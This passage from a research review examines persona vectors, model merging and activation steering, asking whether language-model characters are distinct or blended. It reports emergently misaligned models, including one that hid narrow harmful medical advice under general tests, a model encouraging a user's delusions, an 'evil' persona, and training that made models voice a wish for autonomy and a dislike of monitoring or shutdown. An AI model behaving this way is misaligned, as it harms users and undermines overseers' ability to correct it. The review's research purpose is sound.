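Adding a single vector worked well. As Sun and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.1 to 2.0, the trait's score changed with it, with a correlation above 0.9. They could move agreeableness anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9. At a coefficient of 1, the disagreeable model wrote that it was only interested in people who could help it, and at 2 it wrote "you're just a pawn in my game".

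They next merged five vectors at once, one for each trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The average correlation between coefficient and score fell to 0.575 with plain task arithmetic and 0.646 with DaRE. It was 0.577 with TIES alone and 0.834 when the five traits were described in a prompt instead. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correlations were similar for task arithmetic (0.548) and DaRE (0.613) but much lower for TIES alone (0.313).

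Sun and colleagues attribute the fall to interference because the ten vectors overlap, with cosine similarities above 0.3, far higher than unrelated vectors would have. The vectors probably overlap because all ten datasets taught the model to chat like a person with a personality.

But much of the fall could come simply from the narrower range of coefficients. Instruction-following got worse when the five coefficients added up to more than 2, so the researchers kept each one at 0.4 or below. A narrower range lowers a correlation even if nothing else changes. Suppose that a trait's score rises in a straight line with the coefficient, plus some random error, and that low-trait vectors count as negative. If the correlation is 0.95 for coefficients between −2 and 2, the same line and error give a correlation of about 0.57 between −0.4 and 0.4. Interference probably still plays some part, since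 DaRE improved the correlation over the same range. The comparison with prompting is unfair to merging, because the prompts weren't limited to a narrower range. When the models wrote about themselves in 300 words, the correlations between the intended traits and the models' choice of words were similar for DaRE (0.304) and prompting (0.289).

### Subtraction does not give the opposite character

Sun and colleagues report that subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait and subtracting a low-trait vector raised it. Their figures support only the first claim, because subtracting the low-trait vectors left all five trait scores below the original model's, although extraversion fell by only 0.05.

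The overlap between vectors could explain this. Suppose that the high and low vectors for a trait are

φ_high = c + d and φ_low = c − d,

where c is what they share, d is specific to the trait, and the two are at right angles. A cosine similarity of 0.3 would mean that c accounts for 65% of each vector's squared length. Subtracting the low vector changes the weights by d − c, so it pushes the trait up but also removes the shared part.

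The scores fit this explanation. Subtracting the low vector left the trait 0.9 points higher, on average, than subtracting the high vector, so the vectors do carry some information about direction. But that gap is only a third as large as the gap between adding the high vector and adding the low one. Scores fell by about one point on average across both kinds of subtraction. The models also began to say that, as an AI, they had no feelings, which a judge might score as low on almost any trait. Subtraction may therefore have weakened the models' ability to play a person at all, without making them play a person with the opposite trait.

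Subtraction works better for suppressing an unwanted trait. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) tested a Llama model under conditions where it scored between 92 and 98 out of 100 for being evil, making things up and flattering users. Subtracting ordinary task vectors reduced these scores to 9, 26 and 32. Contrastive weight steering reduced them further, to 2, 3 and 25. This method uses the difference between a model trained on a trait and one trained on its opposite, so that anything they share cancels out. But using it to remove the tendency to make things up also cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 77% to 0.3%, which suggests that even a contrastive vector can contain much more than the intended trait.

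### An extraverted Beethoven

Sun and colleagues also merged personality vectors into models they had trained to play particular characters. When they combined a Beethoven vector at a strength of 0.6 with a high-extraversion vector at 1.4, Beethoven's extraversion rose from 2.4 to 3.9. Weakening the Beethoven vector can explain only a little of this increase, because the original model scored only 2.8.

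The unmerged Beethoven model, when asked whether it was sometimes shy, said it was and described an isolated childhood. The merged model replied, "Shy? Me? I am not shy. I am a master of my craft." It kept Beethoven's name and music but lost his reserve. In a similar test, a Voldemort model with low conscientiousness said that "plans are for the weak".

These replies are hard to explain if the model only has a fixed stock of characters, since hardly anyone has written about an outgoing Beethoven. They also add to the traits being merged. Voldemort's contempt for planning suits his character and gives him a motive for being careless that neither "Voldemort" nor "careless" implies, much like the details people invent for a Harvard-educated carpenter. The evidence is thin, though, because only a handful of replies were published, and they don't show whether the same motive would reappear in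 other conversations.

### Ordinary combinations and missing spread

We can learn little about incoherent characters from the 32 combinations of Big Five traits. Psychologists chose these traits partly because they vary largely independently in people, so someone can easily be imaginative, careless, outgoing, unkind and calm. If a model expresses all five traits weakly, the reason is not that such a person is impossible. A better test would be to merge traits that conflict, such as scrupulous honesty and a habit of manipulating people, or to merge the high and low vectors for the same trait.

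Such a test might still miss the character that a model would form if it learned both traits together. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) reports the same problem with a skill. The researchers studied models that answer questions about another model's activations, and asked them to discover a secret word that the other model was hiding. A model trained on two related tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with at most 9.5% for models trained on either task alone and at most 12.6% for any merge of the two. Between 63% and 70% of the weight change from joint training, measured by squared size, could not be reproduced by scaling and adding the two separate changes. If character works the same way, two merged traits might lack the motive that would connect them in a jointly trained model.

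Average scores are also a problem because, as with the models that switched personality partway through a conversation, a blend and a mixture can have the same average. Suppose a merged model scores 3 for extraversion. If it were moderately outgoing in every answer, the standard deviation of its ratings would be close to 0, and if its ratings were all 1s and 5s, it would be 2. Even a spread of 2 could come from one person who loves parties and hates public speaking, so a tester would also need to know which answers came from the same interview. Sun and colleagues report averages for their merged models but not the spread of individual answers.

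### Gradual and sudden change

Interpolation tests the separable-character picture more directly. If the strong form of the picture is right, a model's character should stay much the same as λ increases and then flip, with many traits changing at once. If characters blend, or if traits are separate from one another, the change should be more gradual.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis found that style changed gradually between the two extremes. Politeness, formality and simplicity rose almost linearly, while sentiment and humour changed more in the middle than near the ends. Scores remained predictable beyond the extremes, up to about double strength, after which the text began to break down.

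The habit of writing out reasoning before answering changes much more suddenly. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) interpolated between two versions of Qwen3-4B, an Instruct model that answers directly and a Thinking model that first writes out its reasoning in a marked section. On competition mathematics, the share of answers with a completed reasoning section was 1.4% at λ = 0.4, 59.6% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.6. The same jump appeared on instruction-following and science questions. An average would not show that the halfway model wrote a reasoning section in some answers and left it out of others, rather than writing half a section each time.

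*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) studied the same pair of models and describes the transition as smooth. Accuracy rose steadily, and the main dimension of variation in the models' internal states followed λ closely (correlation 0.974). But across five mathematics tests, the share of answers with a reasoning section rose from 0% at λ = 0.3 to 64% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. At 0.5, the share ranged from 83% on the easiest test to 50% on one of the hardest, so the balance between the two habits depended on the question.

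A sudden change in behaviour can come from a smooth change in the logits. When logits add, the log-odds of writing a reasoning section move in a straight line:

log(p / (1 − p)) = (1 − λ)a + λb,

where a and b are the log-odds in the two parent models. Suppose that the Instruct model would write the section once in a billion answers and the Thinking model would omit it once in a billion. The merged model would then write it 1.6% of the time at λ = 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 98.4% at 0.6, much as Wu and colleagues found. If the parents were only 90% sure of their opposite habits, the figures would be 39%, 50% and 61%. A jump may therefore show only that the parents were very sure of themselves, and not that two separate characters exist.

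Refusals can also disappear suddenly. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) made random changes of increasing size to the weights of four chat models and gave them 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing and then abruptly stopped, while their general abilities declined gradually. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model's weights can move much further along the direction of its safety training than along harmful directions before the model becomes unsafe. But random changes don't lead from one character to another, and refusing is only one behaviour. Peng and colleagues also switched off random sampling, so a tiny change in the logits could turn a refusal into compliance. If most requests switch at about the same size of weight change, refusals will drop suddenly even if the logits change gradually.

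### From a misaligned model to a benign one

Zhou and Rodolà most directly tested whether a harmful character fades gradually or switches abruptly. They mixed the adapters of emergently misaligned models with a benign adapter, which was trained on an unrelated task and scaled to a similar size. In a second experiment, they merged a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on risky financial advice. An automated judge counted harmful answers to general questions. The table shows how much of the broad misalignment remained after merging. When both parents were misaligned, 100% means that the merged model was as misaligned as a weighted average of its parents.

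| Weight on the partner | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 8B, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen 14B, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Llama 8B, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

With a benign partner, misalignment fell gradually, without the single jump seen in the reasoning models. It fell faster than the partner's share rose, and almost none was left at an equal mix. The speed also depends on the partner. Without the rescaling, mixing in just 10% of one strongly aligned adapter removed the misalignment completely.

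When the partner model was also misaligned, most of the misalignment survived at every merging weight, even though the two models had learned different kinds of bad advice. PSM has a natural explanation, which is that both sets of training would be evidence for the same malicious Assistant. Two separately learned habits of giving bad advice would be less likely to reinforce each other on unrelated questions. But the misalignment would also survive if both models had learned a general disposition to be harmful that wasn't part of any character.

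Merging reduced the narrow harm less than the broad harm. With 40% of the weight on the benign partner, the Qwen model trained on medical advice kept 37% of its misalignment on medical questions but only 10% on general ones. Across four misaligned models and seven weights, a significantly larger share of the narrow harm remained in 22 of 28 comparisons, and a significantly smaller share in none. Someone who tested such a merged model only with general questions might conclude that it was safe when it still gave dangerous medical advice.

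This result counts against the simplest kind of mixture. If one malicious persona produced both the medical and the general harmful answers, and merging only made that persona less likely, both kinds of harm would have shrunk by the same proportion. Either the malicious persona must be more likely to appear when the question is medical, or the two kinds of harm must come from partly separate dispositions. The same two explanations best fit the models that behaved harmfully but described themselves as safe.

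No published study seems to have tracked both the spread of answers and several traits on the way from a misaligned model to an aligned one. Zhou and Rodolà report the share of answers that fell below a cut-off for alignment, which cannot show whether harmful answers became rarer or milder. The narrow harm outlasted the broad harm at every cut-off they tried, but they do not report the full range of scores for repeated answers to the same question. They also merged only adapters, so merging all of a model's weights might give a different result.

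The scores could help distinguish a mixture from a blend. At a weight of 0.3, the Qwen model kept 37% of its broad misalignment. If a malicious persona was appearing less often, as in a mixture, the worst answers should be as bad as the original model's, but if the character itself was fading, as in a blend, even the worst answers should be milder.

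## Looking for distinct personas in a model's activations

A model that alternates between two characters can have the same average scores as a model that blends them. Researchers can sometimes use a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it answers, to help tell the two apart. If a model contains distinct characters, its activations should fall into separate groups when it enacts them, with few in between.

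### Extracting and adding a persona vector

For every token, a model computes a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which each layer updates in turn. The list at a given layer can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A persona vector is a direction in that space. Despite its name, it usually tracks a single trait, such as flattery, rather than a whole character.

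*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) presents an automated method for finding these directions, and *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao et al., 2026) uses the same method. Another language model writes five pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite, and 40 questions that should bring the trait out. The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of instruction, and the rest are kept for testing. The persona vector v is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of answers, much like the directions for harm and self-description that Weckauff and colleagues compared.

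To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of this vector to the activations h at one layer while the model writes:

h ← h + αv.

The table shows how strongly Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct expressed four traits, on a scale from 0 to 100, when Feng and colleagues steered it with different values of α.

| | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
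| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Three of the vectors worked very well. The model barely became more self-interested, which Feng and colleagues attribute to its safety training.

Chen and colleagues extracted seven vectors from two small models, including ones for evil, flattery and making things up. According to Beckmann and Butlin, these vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality and could be used to control the change.

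A persona vector can also be used to measure a trait. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) scores a model by where its activations under a neutral prompt lie between its activations under two opposed prompts. If the introverted extreme scores 10 and the extraverted extreme scores 90, a model three quarters of the way from the first to the second scores 70. Across ten variations of the questions, the extraversion score of Qwen2.5 7B had a standard deviation of 2.5 points out of 100, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 on two ordinary questionnaires.

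One would expect this if the model had a settled disposition that questionnaires measured badly, as noisy access suggests. But the method averages activations, so it can't distinguish a mixture from a blend, just as an average score can't.

### Several features behind emergent misalignment

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a misaligned version of GPT-4o with the original, without starting from a list of traits. They looked for the features, or meaningful directions in the activations, that had changed most. The most important one represented a toxic persona, but they also found several related to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic feature made the model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment.

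The features could all belong to one character, since toxic people are often sarcastic. Training could also have strengthened several characters, or several dispositions that belong to no character. Beckmann and Butlin note that Wang's features are not at right angles to one another and that Chen's vectors shift together during fine-tuning, which counts against completely separate dispositions. To distinguish one character from several, researchers would need to know whether the toxic and sarcastic features are active in the same answers or in different ones.

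### A map of 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped many characters at once in *The Assistant Axis*. They told three open models to play 275 roles, ranging from an evaluator to a ghost and a hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, giving 1,200 answers. An automated judge sorted the answers by whether the model fully became the character, kept its identity as an AI while showing some of the character's attributes, or didn't play the role.

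The researchers averaged the activations for each role separately for full and partial role-play, which gave many roles two vectors. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. The table shows how many of these directions, or components, they needed to explain 70% of the variance among the role vectors, and some of the roles at each end of the first component.

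| | Role vectors | Components needed | One end of the first component | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | Bohemian, trickster, bard | Engineer, analyst, researcher |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | Ghost, hermit, wraith | Interpreter, tutor, evaluator |

The first component was very similar in all three models, with roles' positions along it correlating at more than 0.92 between any two models. The models' ordinary Assistant answers fell very near the analyst end of this component, but well inside the range on the next nine components. The later components were harder to interpret. The second ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic roles in Gemma.

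Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. The main direction again separated traits typical of the Assistant, such as conscientious, methodical and calm, from traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter. The models therefore seem to represent many traits as going together. This suggests a character more than a set of separate dispositions, although "methodical" and "conscientious" would probably have similar vectors in any model that represented the words' meanings.

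The Assistant Axis is the difference between the default Assistant's average activations and the average across all fully played roles. It closely resembled the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. This component may have been more prominent because many roles had two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play, and the judge separated the two largely by whether the model still identified as an AI.

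Some of this structure seems to predate post-training. When the researchers pushed base models towards the Assistant end, they more often continued the phrase "My job is to" with a supportive profession, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a spiritual purpose. The role components were also nearly the same in Gemma's base and chat versions. This is weaker evidence because the base model was given answers that the chat model had written, so some of the similarity may come from the text.

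### Moving away from the Assistant

Steering along the axis changes how a model describes its identity. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Gemma more often adopted nonhuman identities, while Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones equally often. With very strong steering, Llama and Gemma wrote in a mystical, theatrical style.

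Models can also drift along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models they studied stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing but moved away during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Qwen came to encourage a user's delusions about AI consciousness, telling them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind."

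To prevent this, the researchers set a minimum position τ on the axis. If v is the axis, scaled to a length of one, their method changes the activations to

h + max(τ − ⟨h, v⟩, 0) v,

where ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position. A model at 2 with a minimum of 5 gets pushed up by 3, while a model at 6 is left alone. This technique, called activation capping, reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a malicious role by nearly 60%, without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. It also stopped Qwen from encouraging the delusions. Position on the axis therefore affects behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

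Drift along the axis shows that a model is becoming less like the Assistant, but not which character, if any, it is becoming. Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, yet a model that has just played a demon is more likely to answer a harmful question than one that has just played an angel.

### Why few dimensions don't mean separate characters

The number of components is the number of directions in which the role vectors vary, and the vectors can be spread smoothly or clustered in any number of dimensions. The small number of components therefore doesn't show that a model has a small number of characters.

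For example, suppose that all the roles lie along one line. In one model, half are at −1 and half are at 1. In another, they are spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73. Both sets have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so principal component analysis finds a single component that explains all the variance in each, even though only the first has two sharply separated groups. Distinct clusters can also require many dimensions. For instance, 20 equally distant clusters would need 19, so Llama's higher count is no evidence that its characters are less distinct than Gemma's.

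A plot of the role vectors wouldn't show whether the personas are distinct either. The researchers chose the roles, so a gap in the plot might only mean that they didn't think of a role that would fall there. Each vector is also an average over many answers. If a model answered as a gentle ghost half of the time and a vengeful ghost the other half, its "ghost" vector would lie between the two, perhaps where no single answer lies.

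The activations for individual answers would be more informative, but they also contain much besides character. In ordinary chat answers, the components of the role map explained only 19–34% of the variation in activations, and Lu and colleagues think most of the rest reflects content and grammar. Clusters in the raw activations might therefore correspond to subjects, such as cooking and law, rather than to personas.

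### Gateways, spaces and regions

Beckmann and Butlin organise this research around three hypotheses. The first is that persona vectors are gateway features, single directions that shape behaviour in most or all contexts. The second is that these vectors together form a persona space, in which a model's position specifies its general character. The third is that this space contains stable regions that correspond to coherent personas.

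Beckmann and Butlin begin their case for gateways with emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code can't plausibly teach a model to invite Hitler to dinner, so the model must already have been able to produce malicious answers on many subjects. Fine-tuning only has to make that ability accessible, and it can do so by adding a fixed vector to the activations, as steering does. Steering also works best in a narrow band of middle layers. In Feng's tests, the carelessness vector raised the trait score to 84 at layer 20, but to less than 18 at layers 5, 10, 15 and 25. Beckmann and Butlin take this pattern to mean that persona vectors select among later computations instead of adjusting an answer already formed.

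This evidence is fairly strong for broad effects, but not for effects in all contexts. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained were harmful mainly when a question resembled their training data, so the context can determine whether the mechanism behind this behavior is active.

Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for a persona space promising but limited, because it comes from one study of three open models. Even if the first two hypotheses are true, they don't show that characters are separable, because a smooth space in which every character shades into the next could also have gateways and very few dimensions. The strong form of the separable-character picture depends on the third hypothesis.

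### Evidence for separate regions

A region in Beckmann and Butlin's sense must have natural boundaries, hold a model once it settles there, and produce broadly coherent behaviour across unrelated subjects. They propose three candidates.

The first is the Assistant, which post-training is designed to favour. In the conversation about AI consciousness, Qwen left this region only under sustained pressure from the user. The second is an "evil" persona. Training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports moved models' activations in highly correlated directions, and a model that has become evil during a conversation is difficult to steer back. The third is "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the conscious being that some users believe they have awakened in a chatbot. Training a model on only 600 short exchanges in which a model claims to be conscious also makes it express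 a desire for autonomy and a dislike of being monitored or shut down.

Models can play far more than three characters, and Beckmann and Butlin treat most of these as shallow roles on top of a deeper persona. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which researchers have induced Voldemort more deeply does not. Models that convincingly play historical figures keep most of their internal representation of what is true, whereas emergent misalignment changes it more broadly. This distinction is useful, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because unless researchers measure depth separately, they could call any character that blends with others a mere role.

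The evidence that models tend to move in certain directions is clearer than the evidence for boundaries between personas. Two models can move in the same direction across a smooth space and stop at different points, so a shared direction doesn't show that there is a boundary. Weckauff's harmful models split into two groups, and only one group described themselves as misaligned. Either all of these models are in one evil region where behaviour is not very coherent, or harmful training doesn't always lead to that region.

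The drift towards Aura is also ambiguous. Beckmann and Butlin describe Qwen as moving steadily away from the Assistant, which one would expect in a smooth space. Crossing a boundary should look more like slow movement followed by a sudden slide.

Lu and colleagues found further reason to doubt that the regions are sticky. The content of a user's latest message predicted 53–77% of the variance in the model's next position on the Assistant Axis, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message. In another conversation, Qwen was playing a broker who helped with insider trading, and a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to the Assistant's usual range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, it refused half the time.

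Lu and colleagues take this return as evidence that the model tends to revert to the Assistant, but it could equally show that how-to questions call for Assistant-like answers. The statistical result isn't decisive either, because conversations tend to stay on one subject. In a long discussion of grief, every message might predict a position far from the Assistant, and none would predict much movement, whether or not the model resisted change.

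Resistance to change is not enough to show separate regions anyway. Suppose x is a model's position on a scale from Aura at −1 to the Assistant at 1, and after each neutral message it moves to

x′ = x + ½(x − x³).

A model that starts at 0.1 will reach 0.998 after eight messages, and one that starts at −0.1 will reach −0.998. There are two regions with a boundary at 0. Now suppose instead that

x′ = 0.8x + 0.2u,

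where u is the position that the latest message calls for. This model also changes slowly, but if both starting points get the same messages, they end up in nearly the same place. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by steering a model to many positions between the Assistant and Aura, switching off the steering, and continuing each conversation with the same neutral messages.

### How a persona lasts from one reply to the next

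Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on the conversation in which Qwen 3 32B becomes Aura. In the first, they used activation capping to keep the model near the Assistant, but only while it was writing. They then compared its activations with those from the uncapped conversation. As expected, the capped model stayed near the Assistant while writing its replies. But while reading the user's messages, its position on the axis was almost the same as the uncapped model's.

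They suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during the user's turns, and its own persona only when it writes. If so, a model's activations leave the persona region during the user's turns and come back when the model writes, and something must determine where they return.

The second experiment looked for that something in the model's cache, which stores information about each token in a conversation. The model uses this information when it processes later tokens, through a mechanism called attention. After the model had processed the Aura conversation, the researchers pushed the cached information towards the Assistant by about 15% at 16 of the model's 64 layers. They changed only the entries for the model's own earlier words and left the text unchanged.

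They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the edited model always called itself a "language model". On 12 further questions about experience, morality and safety, an automated judge rated the answers from 0 (fully the Assistant) to 9 (fully Aura). The average fell from 5.5 for the unedited model to 2.1 for the edited one.

This is good evidence that a persona can persist through a model's stored activations as well as through the text of the conversation. This could be how one persona lasts for a whole conversation, as some mixtures require. But Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the experiment is preliminary because it used one model and one conversation. It also did not test for a boundary, and the average of 5.5 fits a blend as well as a mixture.

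The complete change of name doesn't settle this either, because a gradual internal change can flip the most likely answer, as with the merged models that suddenly began to write out their reasoning. It would help to repeat the edit at many strengths between 0 and 15% and see whether the answers about identity, morality and safety all change at the same strength.

### One preference direction for different personas

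Distinct personas can share internal mechanisms. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, found a direction in a model's activations that tracks how much the model likes a task. Beckmann and Butlin report that in the default Assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and only weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model adopted an evil persona, the same direction became strongly active for phishing.

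The same direction therefore seems to represent what the persona wants, whichever persona is active. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) similarly found that one direction represents which claims the current persona treats as true.

These results count against the idea that a model has one fixed set of preferences and that a persona only changes how the model expresses them. They also rule out the crudest version of the separable-character picture, in which each persona has its own circuits for wanting and believing. Personas could still be separate characters if they share circuits, just as two people can hold opposite values with the same kind of brain. Shared circuits would even help explain why many preferences can change together when the persona changes. But they could equally support a persona halfway between the Assistant and the evil one, so they are not evidence that personas occupy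 separate regions.

### When two traits point in opposite directions

Researchers can add several persona vectors at once, which is a way of combining traits without changing a model's weights. Ma and colleagues present a theorem about when this should work. They start with the vector for one trait, v₁, at full strength and add a second, v₂, at a strength of λ:

h(λ) = h + v₁ + λv₂.

The result depends on the cosine similarity c between the two vectors. If c is zero or positive, a large enough λ expresses both traits almost fully. If c is negative, no value of λ does.

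The theorem depends on three main assumptions. Each vector, added alone, must produce its trait almost perfectly. For small changes, a trait's strength must increase almost linearly as the activations move along the trait's direction. Finally, adapting a model to a trait must mostly amplify the part of the model's activations that already points in the trait's direction.

The conflict comes from the geometry of the two vectors. If both have a length of one, the activations move 1 + λc along the first direction and c + λ along the second. The table shows these movements for c = −0.5. A movement of 1 expresses a trait fully.

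| λ | First trait | Second trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The second trait reaches full strength only when the first has fallen to a quarter. Researchers can avoid this by adjusting both strengths. Adding each vector at a strength of 1 / (1 + c), which is 2 in this example, moves the activations by 1 along each vector. This works for any two vectors that are not exact opposites. The theorem therefore shows that adjusting one strength is not enough, but it doesn't rule out a model having both traits.

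This requires a larger push. At c = −0.5, the combined vector is twice as long as either vector alone, and at c = −0.9 it is about 4.5 times as long. Such a large push may take the model well outside the range where traits change linearly. Ma and colleagues do not include a proof of the theorem, and their experiments test the stability of their personality scores, not the theorem.

They call traits with a negative c "contradictory", but these traits need not contradict each other in a person. In Feng's model, the vectors for "calm" and "careless" have a cosine similarity of −0.71, although plenty of people are both. The vectors for "calm" and "dependable" have a similarity of 0.75, which Feng and colleagues attribute to a cultural stereotype. So the angle between two vectors may show that a combination is unusual in the training text, but not that it is incoherent.

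### A new character, a compromise or worse text

Feng and colleagues found that the effects of trait vectors often add up. When they combined the vectors for "inventive" and "nervous", the model scored 87.9 and 44.8 for those traits, compared with 88.4 and 45.6 when they used each vector alone. The nervous vector also made the model more careless, and the combined effect on carelessness was exactly the sum of the two separate effects. They also kept the model outgoing while varying how compassionate it was. Its compassion score rose from 85 to 98, while its outgoing score changed by only two points.

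This shows that traits can be recombined quite freely, as we would expect if they were separate dispositions. But neither pair of traits is an unusual combination, which is also true of most of the prompting and merging experiments. The scores also don't show whether the model's nervousness affected what it invented.

In *BILLY*, Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged persona vectors for professions to make models more creative. The models' answers give a better idea of what a combination looks like. When asked to redesign a hospital, a model with the environmentalist vector proposed community gardens, and one with the creative professional vector proposed a "Bioluminous Biome". With the average of the two, the model proposed "Fractal Forests", described as short-lived gardens inside glass domes.

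This answer blends the two professionals by taking its subject from one and its style from the other, rather than following only one or giving each a paragraph. An automated judge rated the combined answers as more original than those produced with the creative vector alone, even though the combined vector moved the activations less far in the creative direction. This suggests the result was not a simple average. Going from one vector to three improved the ratings, but adding up to four more made little further difference. If Pai and colleagues kept the total strength fixed, each of seven vectors would have had only a seventh of it, which might explain why the gains stopped.

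A prompt specifying both professions worked less well, moving the activations towards the creative professional but away from the environmentalist. If noisy access is the explanation, the prompt would have failed to reach the combined persona it described, and direct steering avoids that failure.

Some of the apparent creativity may be a side effect of steering the model away from the Assistant. The garden domes were supposed to bathe visitors in "iridescent mosaics", which sounds much like the mystical prose that Lu and colleagues got when they steered models far from the Assistant without aiming for a creative persona. They also found that text quality declined under strong enough steering. Text in the early stages of that decline might score higher for originality. In Pai's study, 11 human raters also preferred the steered answers, but for two of the three models their preference was weaker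 than the automated judge's on the same kind of originality test.

None of these experiments shows that combined vectors produce a stable character. Feng's most elaborate system chooses new trait strengths before every reply and did slightly worse when it took earlier turns into account. It beat the unsteered models in 73–91% of comparisons, but it did so by adjusting the character to each situation, for example making a food truck owner sound overwhelmed during a rush.

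Continuous steering also can't show where a model would settle by itself, because the added vector influences every token. Researchers could instead steer a model with vectors for two clashing traits for the first few replies and then stop. If the model has separate persona regions, it should then drift towards the Assistant or another familiar character. If it can sustain a new character, both traits should last, and its explanations for having both should stay the same across replies.
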